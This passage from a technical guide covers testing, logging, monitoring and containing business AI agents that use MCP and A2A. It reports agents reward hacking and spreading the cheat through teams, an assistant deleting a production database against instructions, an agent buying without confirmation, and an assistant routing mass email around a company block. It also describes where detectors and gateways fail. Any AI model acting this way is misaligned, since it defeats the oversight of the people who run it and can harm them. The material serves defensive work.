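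### Studies of faults in MCP servers

Such false successes do occur. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, started from 473 public code repositories and confirmed 833 reports of faults that affected how MCP servers worked. The three largest groups were:

| Type of fault | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defining or running tools, or returning their results | 192 | 23.0% |
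| Data that did not fit its declared format or later use | 147 | 17.6% |
| Stored state and configuration | 143 | 17.2% |

The researchers also surveyed 55 MCP server developers, of whom 73% had encountered faults in running tools and 67% in returning results. Faults in returning results include success messages sent after a tool has failed, which a host will miss if it checks only for error messages.

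*Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 3,282 bug reports from servers built with the Python kit and found that 407, or about 12%, concerned MCP itself. Similarly, in the first study, 80 of a sample of 100 initially selected reports described ordinary programming errors. A company that tests only whether its server follows the protocol will therefore miss most of its bugs.

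Neither study gives the failure rate of a typical server. Both samples left out companies' private servers, and Owotogbe and colleagues chose the repositories with the most fault reports for close study. They collected their data in September 2025, so the faults they found in starting and ending sessions mostly do not apply to servers that use the July 2026 revision.

### Deadlines, cancellation and retry limits

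A job that takes hours should not depend on one open connection. The Model Context Protocol specifies the Tasks extension for work that must survive a dropped connection, and the client uses a task handle to poll for progress. But if the reply containing the handle never arrives, the client cannot poll. The first call therefore needs an idempotency key too, so that a retry returns the existing handle instead of starting a second job.

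Polling too often wastes server capacity. If 200 jobs each poll for progress every two seconds, the server receives 100 requests a second, compared with fewer than seven if they poll every 30 seconds. For a supplier check that takes an hour, the slower rate delays the result by only about 30 seconds at most.

Every job also needs a deadline. In A2A, an agent may pause for input, receive an answer and resume, and Lotfi and colleagues point out that this cycle can repeat without limit. If the manufacturer's payment run starts at 20:00, the payables agent might give the supplier-risk agent until 19:30, and that agent might give the register agent until 19:15. A fixed time of day works better than a duration such as "30 minutes", which would restart at each agent. If the deadline passes without a rating, the payables agent sends the invoice to a clerk and does not treat the missing rating as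 approval.

A deadline that is too short can itself cause failures. One report in the study by Owotogbe and colleagues describes a browser tool that stopped after 15 seconds, while it was still entering text. In another, a command to stop a stream had no effect. The host should therefore treat a cancellation as a request. Before starting a replacement job, it should use the original key to check whether the first job finished.

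Retries multiply along a delegation chain. If three agents in a row each make up to four attempts, the service at the end may receive 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests for one job. Only the agent that calls the failing service should retry, pausing longer after each attempt and stopping at a fixed limit. The others should pass the failure back.

### Agents that wait for one another

Suppose the payables agent asks a supplier-records agent to confirm Harrow's details. The records agent asks the purchasing agent about a recent change, and the purchasing agent asks the payables agent whether Harrow has been paid. If the payables agent doesn't answer any questions until it gets a reply to its own, all three wait forever in a circular wait, or deadlock.

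*SyncPlan* (2026) describes software that detects such loops by keeping a map of which agent is waiting for which. When the map contains a circle, the software asks the coordinating model for a new plan. The manufacturer can do this for its own agents, but cannot see what the credit firm's agent is waiting for. For work involving outside agents, each request can carry a job number and a list of the agents it has passed through. An agent that finds itself on the list refuses the request. This works only if every agent passes the list on, so the deadline remains the final protection.

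Agents can also block one another over records. If one locks the supplier record and then needs the order, while another locks the order and then needs the supplier record, neither can continue. *DPBench* (2026) describes the classical solution, which is to make every agent take locks in the same order. In its tests, however, language-model agents competing for shared resources often chose to wait without forming a circle in which each held what the next one needed. A search for such circles would miss this problem, so the host should also raise an alert when a job has made no progress for a set time.

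## Testing whether agents complete business tasks dependably

A connection test sends a request to the finance server and checks for a valid reply. The payables agent can pass that test every time and still pay invoices against the wrong order. To test whether the agent does its job, the pump manufacturer has to give it whole invoices to process and then check the resulting records.

### Testing in a copy of the system

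The copy should use the same model, prompts, host software, server code and permissions as the live system. The test software restores the database from a saved snapshot before each run, and stand-ins replace the bank, the email server and the credit firm's agent. The test credentials must not work on the live system. One case might look like this:

```
{
  "case": "harrow-lost-reply",
  "start_from": "snapshot-2026-11-02",
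  "invoice": "HC-1193.pdf",
  "faults": [                          // the server saves, but its reply never arrives
    { "tool": "create_payment", "type": "reply_lost_after_save" }
  ],
  "expected": {
    "payments_added": [
      { "supplier_id": "S-2208", "invoice_no": "HC-1193", "amount_cents": 4820000 }
    ],
    "other_changes": "none"            // compares the whole database
  },
  "runs": 5
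}
```

After each run, the test software compares the database with the expected state. It does not count the agent's own report, which proved unreliable in Li's retry tests.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of check to customer service. A language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent has to follow company policy while it changes orders or bookings. A run succeeds if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a later version, τ²-bench, which added telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) reports that AppWorld, a test with nine simulated apps, explicitly checks for changes the task did not call for. The manufacturer needs that check too, because an agent could pay Harrow correctly but also overwrite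 another supplier's address.

The expected answers can be wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. The benchmark also expected the agent to refuse to change a basic economy booking, but Claude Opus 4.5 made the change legitimate by upgrading the cabin first, according to an Anthropic passage quoted in dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025). The manufacturer should therefore have two accountants solve each case separately, and have someone read every failed run before counting it against the agent.

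Simulated customers are another weak point, as *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that they are unreliable stand-ins for people. The payables agent mostly reads documents, so the manufacturer can avoid this problem by testing the agent on past invoices, including crooked scans and invoices with misspelt names, and having real clerks answer its questions.

### Passing once and passing every time

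Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds on 90% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds (pass@5) is 99.999%, and the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is about 59%. Pass@k is useful when someone can discard bad attempts, as a programmer can with draft code. Pass^k is more appropriate for a payment agent because its first attempt takes effect. When τ-bench appeared, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

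The 59% figure assumes that every invoice is equally hard. Suppose instead that the agent always handles 90% of invoices correctly and always fails on the other 10%. Its single-run success rate is still 90%, but its pass^5 is now 90% too. Only repeated runs can distinguish this agent from one that fails at random. If the agent always fails on partial deliveries, the company can send those to a clerk. If it fails at random, no test can identify which invoices to hold back, so the company has to check every payment.

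### How errors add up over a long job

The same multiplication applies to the steps of one job. If a job has 20 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

or 82%. This is too gloomy when the agent can recover from its errors, as it usually can after mistyping an order number. Suppose checks catch nine errors in ten and the agent then corrects them. Only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance of a correct job rises to 0.999^20, or 98%.

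The 82% figure is realistic when nobody notices the errors or nobody can reverse them. A 30-step job that only reads and compares records may therefore be safer than a three-step job that ends in a bank transfer. The manufacturer gains most by placing its checks just before the payment.

### What repeated runs have found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on the corrected τ-bench tasks and on GAIA, a set of research tasks that involve web browsing and files. They ran each task five times, tried five rewordings of each request, injected tool and login faults with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data that tools returned. They scored each task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.36 if four of the five succeed.

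Consistency was low for all the models and had improved little over 24 months of releases. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can attempt a task in more ways. Most models handled the injected faults well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. The manufacturer should therefore test with the same invoice in several layouts and wordings. Its fault tests should include a request that is still in progress and one that the network delivers twice, since these caused the most duplicates in Li's tests.

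The models also rated their own confidence after each task. Newer models' average ratings were closer to their actual success rates, but on GAIA their ratings were not much better than older models' at separating successes from failures. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every invoice and gets 90% right is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the manufacturer choose which invoices to send to a clerk.

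In the airline tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models committed the fewest violations, although a language model did the judging and the study included no models released after mid-2026. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working unsupervised.

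### Benchmarks with real tools

Several benchmarks connect agents to working MCP servers. In 2025, *MCP-Universe* tested models on 11 servers for jobs such as financial analysis and code management, and used programs to check the results. GPT-5 completed 44.2% of the tasks and Grok-4 33.3%. Toolathlon has 108 tasks across 32 applications, and Agentpedia lists a June 2026 score of 61.7% for Claude Fable 5.

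*MCP-Atlas* (2026) is larger, with 1,000 tasks, 36 servers and 220 tools. Most tasks need three to six tool calls across several servers. For each task, the agent is given 10 to 25 tools, including some that seem relevant but aren't needed. Scale AI, which runs the benchmark, reports that GPT-5 scored 44.5% at launch and that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached 88.1% by late October 2026.

Part of that rise comes from changes in method. In April 2026, Scale AI upgraded the model that judges the answers, began retrying temporary tool errors and relaxed the step limit. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.3% before these changes and 69.8% after them.

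The pass mark is also too low for payments. The judge splits the correct answer into separate claims, and the agent passes if it earns at least 75% of the available points. If an answer consisted of a supplier, an order, an amount and a due date, an agent could get the amount wrong and still pass.

Tests of longer business jobs give much lower scores. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 professional tasks, which programs grade against hidden answers. Snorkel AI's site also lists results from narrower tests of company work:

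| Benchmark | Best agent, November 2026 | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1, professional tasks | Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% |
| SnorkelManufacturing, decisions from plant and supplier records | Muse Wonder | 27.8% |
| SnorkelFinance 2.0, financial analysis and compliance | Grok 4.6 | 25.1% |
| SnorkelRevOps, sales operations with changes to business records | Gemini 4 Argon | 18.4% |

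Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 77.4% on Agents' Last Exam with partial credit, which means many of the jobs it failed were nearly complete. Partial credit is a fair measure for a report that someone will finish by hand, but it is of little use for judging a payment sent to the right supplier in the wrong amount.

These results show that a high score on short tool-use tasks is weak evidence that an agent can complete long jobs. They don't predict how the payables agent will do, because matching an invoice to an order is simpler than most of the tasks tested.

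The public test closest to the manufacturer's work is probably an accounting benchmark that Mercor, which builds AI evaluations, made with the payments company Ramp. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes agents working inside a fictional company frozen at month-end, with its own accounts, spreadsheets and PDFs. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* explains that the agents get a short request and no list of files. Faulty reasoning was the main cause of 79.2% of Fable 5's failures and 75.0% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, so better search tools would fix only a minority of these models' failures.

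A judging model grades each task against an average of 13.7 criteria, and its grades match those of expert graders 97% of the time. If the 97% applies to individual criteria and the disagreements are independent, the model's grades would differ from the experts' on at least one criterion in about a third of tasks. The manufacturer can avoid this problem for payments by using ordinary code to compare each amount with the expected one.

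### Why teams of agents fail

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published MAST, a taxonomy of failures in teams of agents. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), they built it from 150 records of agents at work, then annotated more than 1,600 records from seven software frameworks. They found 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists repeating a finished step and failing to ask for clarification among the types.

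*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that produced a confident probability estimate even though the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. At the manufacturer, a payment agent could likewise accept "low risk" without checking the evidence behind it. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' argument that better models alone would not remove such failures.

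Newer evidence supports them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of a project manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No solution could meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose between them.

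The teams' software missed more sepsis patients than the single agents' software did. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7, and about 1 point lower with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A company therefore cannot infer how a team will behave from the model's score alone, or from the team's score on another task.

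The researchers trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams tested the complete system on real data less often, and when they noticed harm, they tried to fix it less often. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker in the news task, where it was consistent for only one model.

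Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent responsible for the whole system and free to change any part of it. The sepsis teams that had both performed about as well as the single agent. The study covered only Claude models, and the researchers chose two programming tasks on which earlier work had found a gap. Its numbers therefore do not estimate how an ordinary team would perform.

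### How cheating spreads

Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code that returned the answer the faulty test required.

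When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they worked in teams and were also told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated, nearly always after seeing it marked as rejected. The code still showed them a method that worked. A warning from an honest teammate was effective if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, but 82% did when the record showed it as accepted.

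The cheating partly carried over to new work. On a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32% of the others. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap was smaller, with rates of 39% and 32%.

Most of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Luna, every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. Even so, something similar could plausibly happen at the manufacturer. Suppose the finance system rejects invoices without an order number, and one agent gets an invoice through by entering an old number. Other agents that consult completed cases for guidance will find a method that worked. The manufacturer can limit this by starting each invoice in a new conversation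 and letting agents consult only cases that a clerk has checked.

### When to use a single agent

A single agent is the better choice when the whole job fits in its input and working in parallel would gain nothing. An ordinary invoice meets both conditions. Splitting it among extraction, matching and payment agents adds two handovers and leaves none of them responsible for the payment being right.

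A second agent is worth adding when it needs different permissions, such as a reader without access to the payment tool, or when another company does the work, as in the credit check. The manufacturer should then make one agent responsible for the complete result and test the agents together, because testing them separately would not have found the gaps that Srinivasan and colleagues measured.

### Damage without an attacker

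In July 2025, an AI assistant from Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues list this among cases where agents that seemed capable in internal assessments failed in use. The assistant evidently had access to delete live data. A credential limited to a test copy would have prevented the deletion. Backups that its credential could not reach would have limited the damage from any deletion.

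The same researchers mention that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on people's behalf, bought something without the user's confirmation. A confirmation step protects a buyer only if the agent cannot skip it, so the manufacturer's finance system, not the agent's host, should hold large payments for approval.

### A release test for the payables agent

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum scores an agent must reach before it moves from a trial to live use. For the payables agent, a correct outcome is either the right payment or a handover to a clerk when the invoice needs one. The manufacturer could set these thresholds:

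| Test | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 past invoices, one run each | No wrong payments | Puts the likely error rate below 0.1% |
| The same 3,000 invoices | At least 90% need no clerk | At 300 invoices a day, the other 10% already take clerks two hours |
| 200 varied invoices, five runs each, with changed layouts and wording | At least 95% correct in all five runs | Matches an agent that is right 99% of the time in independent runs |
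| 300 invoices that nobody should pay, such as repeats and bills for undelivered goods | None paid | An agent that pays everything could do well on valid invoices |
| 300 invoices with faults in 20% of tool calls | No duplicates, and every unpaid invoice reaches a clerk | Idempotency keys should prevent duplicates, so even one means the software has a bug |
| Every run above | No changes to unrelated records | A wrong bank account can misdirect later payments |
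| Attempts to delete records or change bank accounts with the agent's credentials | The server refuses all of them | The protection must work even when the model ignores its instructions |

The first threshold needs so many invoices because wrong payments should be rare. If the true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 3,000 independent invoices would be

0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05

or 5%. A clean result therefore makes a rate of 0.1% or more unlikely. At 300 invoices a day, that rate would mean about three wrong payments every two weeks, which the finance system's own checks and the manager's approval then have a chance to catch. A clean run of only 300 invoices would leave room for an error rate of 1%, or three wrong payments a day. Running those 300 invoices ten times each would not solve this, because the agent may simply repeat its successes on the same invoices.

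A good agent can fail this test by bad luck. With a true error rate of one in 10,000, it would make at least one mistake in about a quarter of such tests. After a failure, staff should find the cause of the error, fix it, and test again on invoices the agent's developers have not seen. If they just rerun the test until the agent passes, they turn a demanding test into pass@k.

These tests use honest invoices, so the manufacturer also needs separate injection tests in which someone keeps adapting the attack. After release, it should repeat the whole test set whenever it changes the model, the prompts, a tool description or the server. If an outside provider runs the model, the provider may change it without notice, so the manufacturer should also run about 50 of the cases every night and stop automatic payments if any case produces a wrong payment.

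## Logging, detecting and stopping a misbehaving agent

An agent that passed every release test can still schedule a wrong payment when it handles live invoices. Staff need a record of what the agent read and did so they can find the cause. To limit the damage, they have to stop the agent and any work it has handed to other agents.

### What to record for each action

The NSA advises companies to log every tool and model call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. A fuller record of the Harrow payment might look like this:

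```
{
  "time": "2026-12-03T14:22:07Z",
  "user": "clerk-17",                  // who started the job
  "agent": "payables-agent",
  "model": "model-x-2026-11-12",       // exact version, not just the family name
  "input_sha256": "41d0...b9",         // full model input, in a restricted store
  "tool": "create_payment",
  "tool_entry_sha256": "c07f...2a",    // the description the model read
  "arguments": { "supplier_id": "S-2208", "po_number": "7731",
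                 "amount_cents": 4820000 },
  "result": { "payment_id": "P-90114" },
  "approval": "manager-04, request A-5521",
  "trace_id": "8c1f0b7a52de4e6f9a3317c4d05be286",
  "span_id": "b7ad6c31f2094e58",       // this call
  "parent_span_id": "5e20c9417fa3d6b8" // the step that led to it
}
```

The model version and the tool hash let staff find every other job that ran under the same conditions. The host should keep the model's input and output in full, because running the same input again may produce a different output.

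The host should write one log entry before it sends a call and another after the reply, so that a crash in between still leaves evidence of the attempt. The finance server should keep its own log. A payment that appears in the server's log but not in the host's suggests a stolen token or a program that bypassed the host. The agent's credentials should not allow it to change either log.

### Following a job from one system to the next

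A trace identifier ties together the entries that different systems write about one job. MCP carries it in the `_meta` field of each request, under the key `traceparent`. For the payment above, the value would be:

```
00-8c1f0b7a52de4e6f9a3317c4d05be286-b7ad6c31f2094e58-01
```

The four parts are the format version, the trace ID for the whole job, the ID of the step that made the call, and a set of flags. The finance server logs the trace ID, creates its own step ID, and passes both on if it contacts the bank. An investigator can then search for the trace ID and rebuild the job as a tree of steps.

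The July 2026 revision of MCP documents the key names for trace context. Cole (2025) argued in *Document OpenTelemetry Trace Context Propagation Conventions* that without documented names, one development kit might add a prefix to the key and break the trace.

Traces can't replace an audit log, because many tracing systems keep only a sample of traces to save space, while an audit log must include every payment. Any caller can also copy or invent a trace ID, so a server should never use one to authorize a request. OpenTelemetry, the open standard that most tracing systems follow, still gives its format for model calls "Development" status in *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. The manufacturer should therefore choose its own field names for the audit log and translate them when the standard changes.

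The manufacturer cannot fully trace a task once the payables agent delegates it to the credit firm. It can send a trace ID, but it cannot see what the firm's agent does with that ID. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, notes that each layer on either side of such a boundary keeps its own records, and advises developers to label theirs with the A2A task and context IDs. If the manufacturer logs task t-9034 beside its own trace ID, it can at least ask the credit firm about the right task. The contract should state how long the firm keeps its records and how quickly it must hand them over.

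The audit trail is also incomplete for agents that run inside another company's software, such as Salesforce, Slack or Microsoft 365. According to The Hacker News' *Radio With No Radar* (2026), an agent that reads customer records and writes case notes within Salesforce sends nothing through the customer's own gateway. The customer has only the logs Salesforce provides. Before switching on such an agent, the manufacturer should run one test job and check whether those logs contain the fields it needs.

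### What a gateway can and cannot see

| Event | What the gateway can do |
|---|---|
| A call to create_payment during an audit | Block it by tool name |
| 900 supplier lookups in ten minutes | Block it by counting calls |
| A lookup of order 7731 that a hidden instruction caused | Nothing, because it looks like any other lookup |
| A payment to the right supplier for goods that never arrived | Nothing, unless it also checks delivery records |
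| A call to a local stdio server on a laptop | Nothing, because the call never crosses the network |

A gateway can check a tool call but usually can't determine the reason for it. The Hacker News describes an employee who asked an assistant to start a mass email. The company's email system blocked it because the list was too long. The assistant could also use the employee's own email account, so it suggested sending the messages that way. Every step was permitted, and the employee agreed without realising that this bypassed the company's system. The company responded by adding a rule that blocks any attempt to reach more than 50 external domains and explains to the user what the tool is about to do.

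This kind of rule works because it limits an action's effect, whatever the reason for the action. Restricting each invoice job to one supplier's records works the same way.

A gateway is also a target because so much traffic passes through it. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that routes requests to model providers. The malicious packages were available for about 40 minutes, and CloudSEK estimated that more than 2,500 organisations were exposed, according to The Hacker News. The manufacturer should vet its gateway as strictly as it vets a tool server, and the finance server should still check every token and payment itself.

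### Uber's detection system

A detector needs the user's request and the steps that led to a call to determine why the agent made it. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ADR*, describe a system that collects both at Uber. They considered a gateway but found that it would capture only part of this information and require changes to the hosts.

ADR, short for Agentic AI Detection and Response, works in three steps:

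1. A small program on each employee's computer reads the files in which the coding tools Cursor, Cline and Claude Code store their sessions. It runs once an hour and reconstructs the prompts, the agent's reasoning, the tool calls and the results.
2. A language model screens every session and dismisses only those that are clearly harmless.
3. A second model investigates the rest. It can read a tool's source code, look up known attack methods and check company policy.

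After more than ten months, ADR covered over 7,200 computers and 10,000 sessions a day. The researchers tested it against three published detectors on a benchmark they built, with 42 malicious tasks and 260 harmless ones:

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Cost per task | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 of 42 | 0 of 260 | $0.024 | 18.5 seconds |
| ALRPHFS | 17 of 42 | 34 of 260 | $0.001 | 9.2 seconds |
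| GuardAgent | 9 of 42 | 30 of 260 | $0.012 | 9.4 seconds |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 of 42 | 40 of 260 | $0.459 | 93.8 seconds |

ADR's lead is probably due in part to the benchmark, which draws on Uber's own security data. On AgentDojo, which other researchers built, ADR caught all 38 attacks and ALRPHFS caught 32, each with three false alarms.

ADR missed a third of the attacks on Uber's benchmark. It did worst on permission abuse, catching one of five cases. In these attacks, an attacker exploits or exceeds the access an agent already has. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but this type of attack should worry the manufacturer most, since a misled payables agent would use its own valid access. Sending every session straight to the second model raised detection from 67% to about 81%, but it also caused two false alarms and increased the cost to $0.031 per task.

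False alarms returned in daily use, where Uber's analysts judged 49% of alerts to be false and another 17% to be real but harmless, mostly caused by the company's own security testers. Only 34% were real problems. Seeing no false alarms in 260 tasks could not have ruled this out. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.5%, there would still be a 27% chance of that result, but 10,000 sessions a day would produce about 50 false alarms a day. Real attacks are also far rarer in daily use than in the benchmark, where they made up 14% of tasks, so false alarms make up a larger share of alerts.

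At the benchmark's price, checking 10,000 sessions a day would cost $240, and checking the manufacturer's 300 invoices would cost about $7. The staff time spent reviewing alerts costs more. Uber had more alerts about leaked passwords and keys than staff could review by hand.

Those alerts also came too late, because the credentials had often already left the company. Uber added a simple pattern check that runs before a prompt leaves the employee's computer. It flagged 212 credentials, of which 206 were real. The check worked well enough without a language model because passwords and keys have recognisable formats.

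The manufacturer can divide the work in the same way. Ordinary code in the finance server should block anything a rule can describe, such as a payment above the value of the goods received. A detector can look for unusual behaviour that is harder to describe in a rule. It can do this between the last invoice of the day and the payment run, when staff can still cancel a payment. The detector will be less useful against data theft, which may be over in seconds.

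### Privacy of the logs

A log detailed enough to reconstruct a payment contains suppliers' bank details and whatever employees typed to the agent. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* prohibits credentials and personal data in logs unless they are necessary and properly protected. This restriction can conflict with the NSA's advice to log exact parameters.

The manufacturer can satisfy both by keeping identifiers, times and hashes in a general log and the full text in a restricted store. The log should use a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key. With an ordinary hash, anyone with the log could recover a bank account number by hashing every possible number until one matches. Neither store should hold tokens.

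Uber automatically removes passwords and keys from the records where it can, keeps the records for 13 months, and lets only security staff read them. Its legal, privacy and risk teams reviewed the system before it went live.

The logs also preserve any malicious instructions the agent read. If staff ask another agent to summarise an incident, that agent will read the same instructions, so it should have no tools that can write or send anything.

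### The NSA's checklist

The NSA's May 2026 guidance is the main official checklist for MCP. For AI agents in general, it refers readers to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian government's cyber security centre published in April. The NSA raises eight concerns. Model Context Protocol changed some of the underlying rules two months later:

| NSA concern | What the July 2026 revision changed | What remains |
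|---|---|---|
| Access control | Requests should name the client | The client writes that name itself, and logins are still optional |
| Unsafe data formats | Limits on the resources a complex schema can use | Tools may now return any JSON value, so servers and hosts must check more |
| Poor approval workflows | A server can ask for confirmation without holding a connection open | A server can change a tool without new approval |
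| Tokens and sessions | No sessions to hijack, and stricter login checks | Token lifetimes, stolen handles and duplicate writes |
| Misconfiguration | Little | A server built for public data may later handle private data |
| Inconsistent behaviour | Every result states whether it is complete | Models can still interpret the same request differently |
| Missing audit logs | Standard names for trace identifiers | No required audit record |
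| Overload | Headers that let a gateway count calls by tool | Each company sets its own limits |

The revision also deprecated MCP's logging feature, which let servers send log messages to clients, and directed developers to OpenTelemetry instead. This does not weaken auditing much, because a malicious server could have falsified those messages.

The NSA makes nine recommendations:

1. Choose maintained servers and audit their code.
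2. Keep tools for public data apart from tools for private data, and filter outgoing traffic.
3. Check every parameter against its format, its expected range and the job it belongs to.
4. Run tools in a sandbox with the least access they need.
5. Sign messages, and give them an expiry time and protection against replay.
6. Treat the output of each tool or model as untrusted input to the next.
7. Log every call and send the logs to the company's existing security monitoring.
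8. Keep an inventory of servers and patch known flaws.
9. Scan the company's network for MCP servers that nobody approved, and repeat the scan, because servers can change ports.

Signing messages is the hardest to adopt, because MCP has no standard signature and both sides would have to agree on one. It would also do little against prompt injection, since a misled agent would sign the harmful request itself. Logging and scanning are easier to start with, because the manufacturer can do both without help from suppliers.

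### Containing an incident

None of the nine recommendations explains how to stop an agent that is already causing harm. Suppose that at 16:10 a clerk finds that the payables agent has scheduled $31,000 for valves that never arrived. The payment run starts at 20:00. Staff could proceed in this order:

1. **Suspend the agent.** They stop the host from starting jobs or sending calls, but keep the state of unfinished jobs as evidence. They also pause the job queue and the program that sends ledger entries, since both can keep working without the model. In the finance system, they put every unpaid payment the agent created on hold.
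2. **Revoke its tokens.** They disable the agent's account and also block it at the finance server, because a token already issued may work until it expires.
3. **Cancel remote tasks.** They list the agent's open tasks at the credit firm and request cancellation of each.
4. **Preserve the logs.** They switch off automatic deletion, copy the logs to storage that the agent's administrators cannot change, and ask the credit firm to keep its own records.
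5. **Find the affected records.** They follow the trace of the bad payment back to its cause. If the cause was a changed tool description, they search for every job with the same description hash, including jobs that only read data.
6. **Reverse the changes.** They cancel the payment and use the compensating actions the programmers planned for other records. They cannot recall data that has left the company, so they warn the suppliers concerned.
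7. **Restart with reduced access.** The agent first has to pass the release test again, with this invoice added. It then returns with permission only to read and suggest, and regains payment rights in stages.

The second and third steps can conflict. A2A requires the remote agent to check that a caller has the right to list or cancel a task. If staff revoke the only credential the credit firm recognises, they can no longer cancel tasks there. The manufacturer should arrange a separate emergency credential in advance that can list and cancel the payables agent's tasks but not create new ones.

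### Why delegated work can continue

Stopping the payables agent's model does not stop the credit firm's agent, which runs on the firm's machines with its own model and credentials. That agent already has the task, and A2A lets it continue working after the client disconnects.

A cancellation request may not stop the work either, since A2A does not guarantee that it succeeds. An MCP server running a long job must acknowledge the request, but Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* states that the server need not stop the work, and the job may still end as completed. Google Cloud's *Method*, the documentation for its A2A cancel command, tells callers to expect no more updates about the task if the agent supports cancellation, so a lack of updates does not prove that the work has stopped.

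The credit firm's agent may also have passed part of the task to the register agent. The credit firm's agent would have to cancel that part itself, and the manufacturer cannot see whether it does. Staff should keep checking each task until it reaches a terminal state, and phone the credit firm if one does not. The host must also ignore late results. Otherwise a "low risk" rating for a cancelled job could reach the webhook overnight and cause the payment process to resume after the restart.

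Finding open tasks is easier in A2A than in MCP. A2A's ListTasks request returns the tasks a client may see, up to 100 per page. It filters by one state at a time, so staff have to search separately for submitted, working and paused tasks. MCP no longer has such a list, so the host needs to save every task handle in permanent storage. If the host loses them, it may be able to recover them from the gateway's log, because clients must put the handle in the Mcp-Name header whenever they check on a task. The log is sensitive too because it may contain these handles.

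The manufacturer can rehearse all seven steps in its test copy, using a stand-in for the credit firm's agent that acknowledges each cancellation but keeps working. The rehearsal succeeds if no payment leaves the test system and staff can name every record the agent changed.

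## Hosted or self-hosted models: data exposure and server security

The log of the Harrow payment keeps the model's full input in a restricted store. If an outside provider runs the model, the provider also receives this text and may keep a copy. It usually receives the text several times, because the model stores nothing between calls and the host resends the conversation at each step. A company that runs its own model avoids sending the text to a provider, but it must secure its own server.

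### Five ways to run a model

| Where the model runs | Who can read prompts and tool results | Who holds the model's logs | Who patches the model server |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's public interface | The provider, within its terms | The provider | The provider |
| The same model through a cloud company | The cloud company, and sometimes the model's developer | Usually the cloud company | The cloud company |
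| Dedicated capacity, reserved for one customer | Whoever operates it | The operator | The operator |
| An open-weight model on rented machines | The company, and in principle the cloud company | The company | The company, except for the hardware |
| An open-weight model on the company's own machines | The company's administrators | The company | The company |

In every case, the company still patches its host and its own MCP servers. Dedicated capacity mainly makes response times more predictable. It does not by itself stop the operator from reading the text.

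The second option is less private than it may sound, because the models can run outside the customer's own account. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, runs the models it offers through Amazon Bedrock in accounts that its Bedrock team owns and that the models' developers cannot enter.

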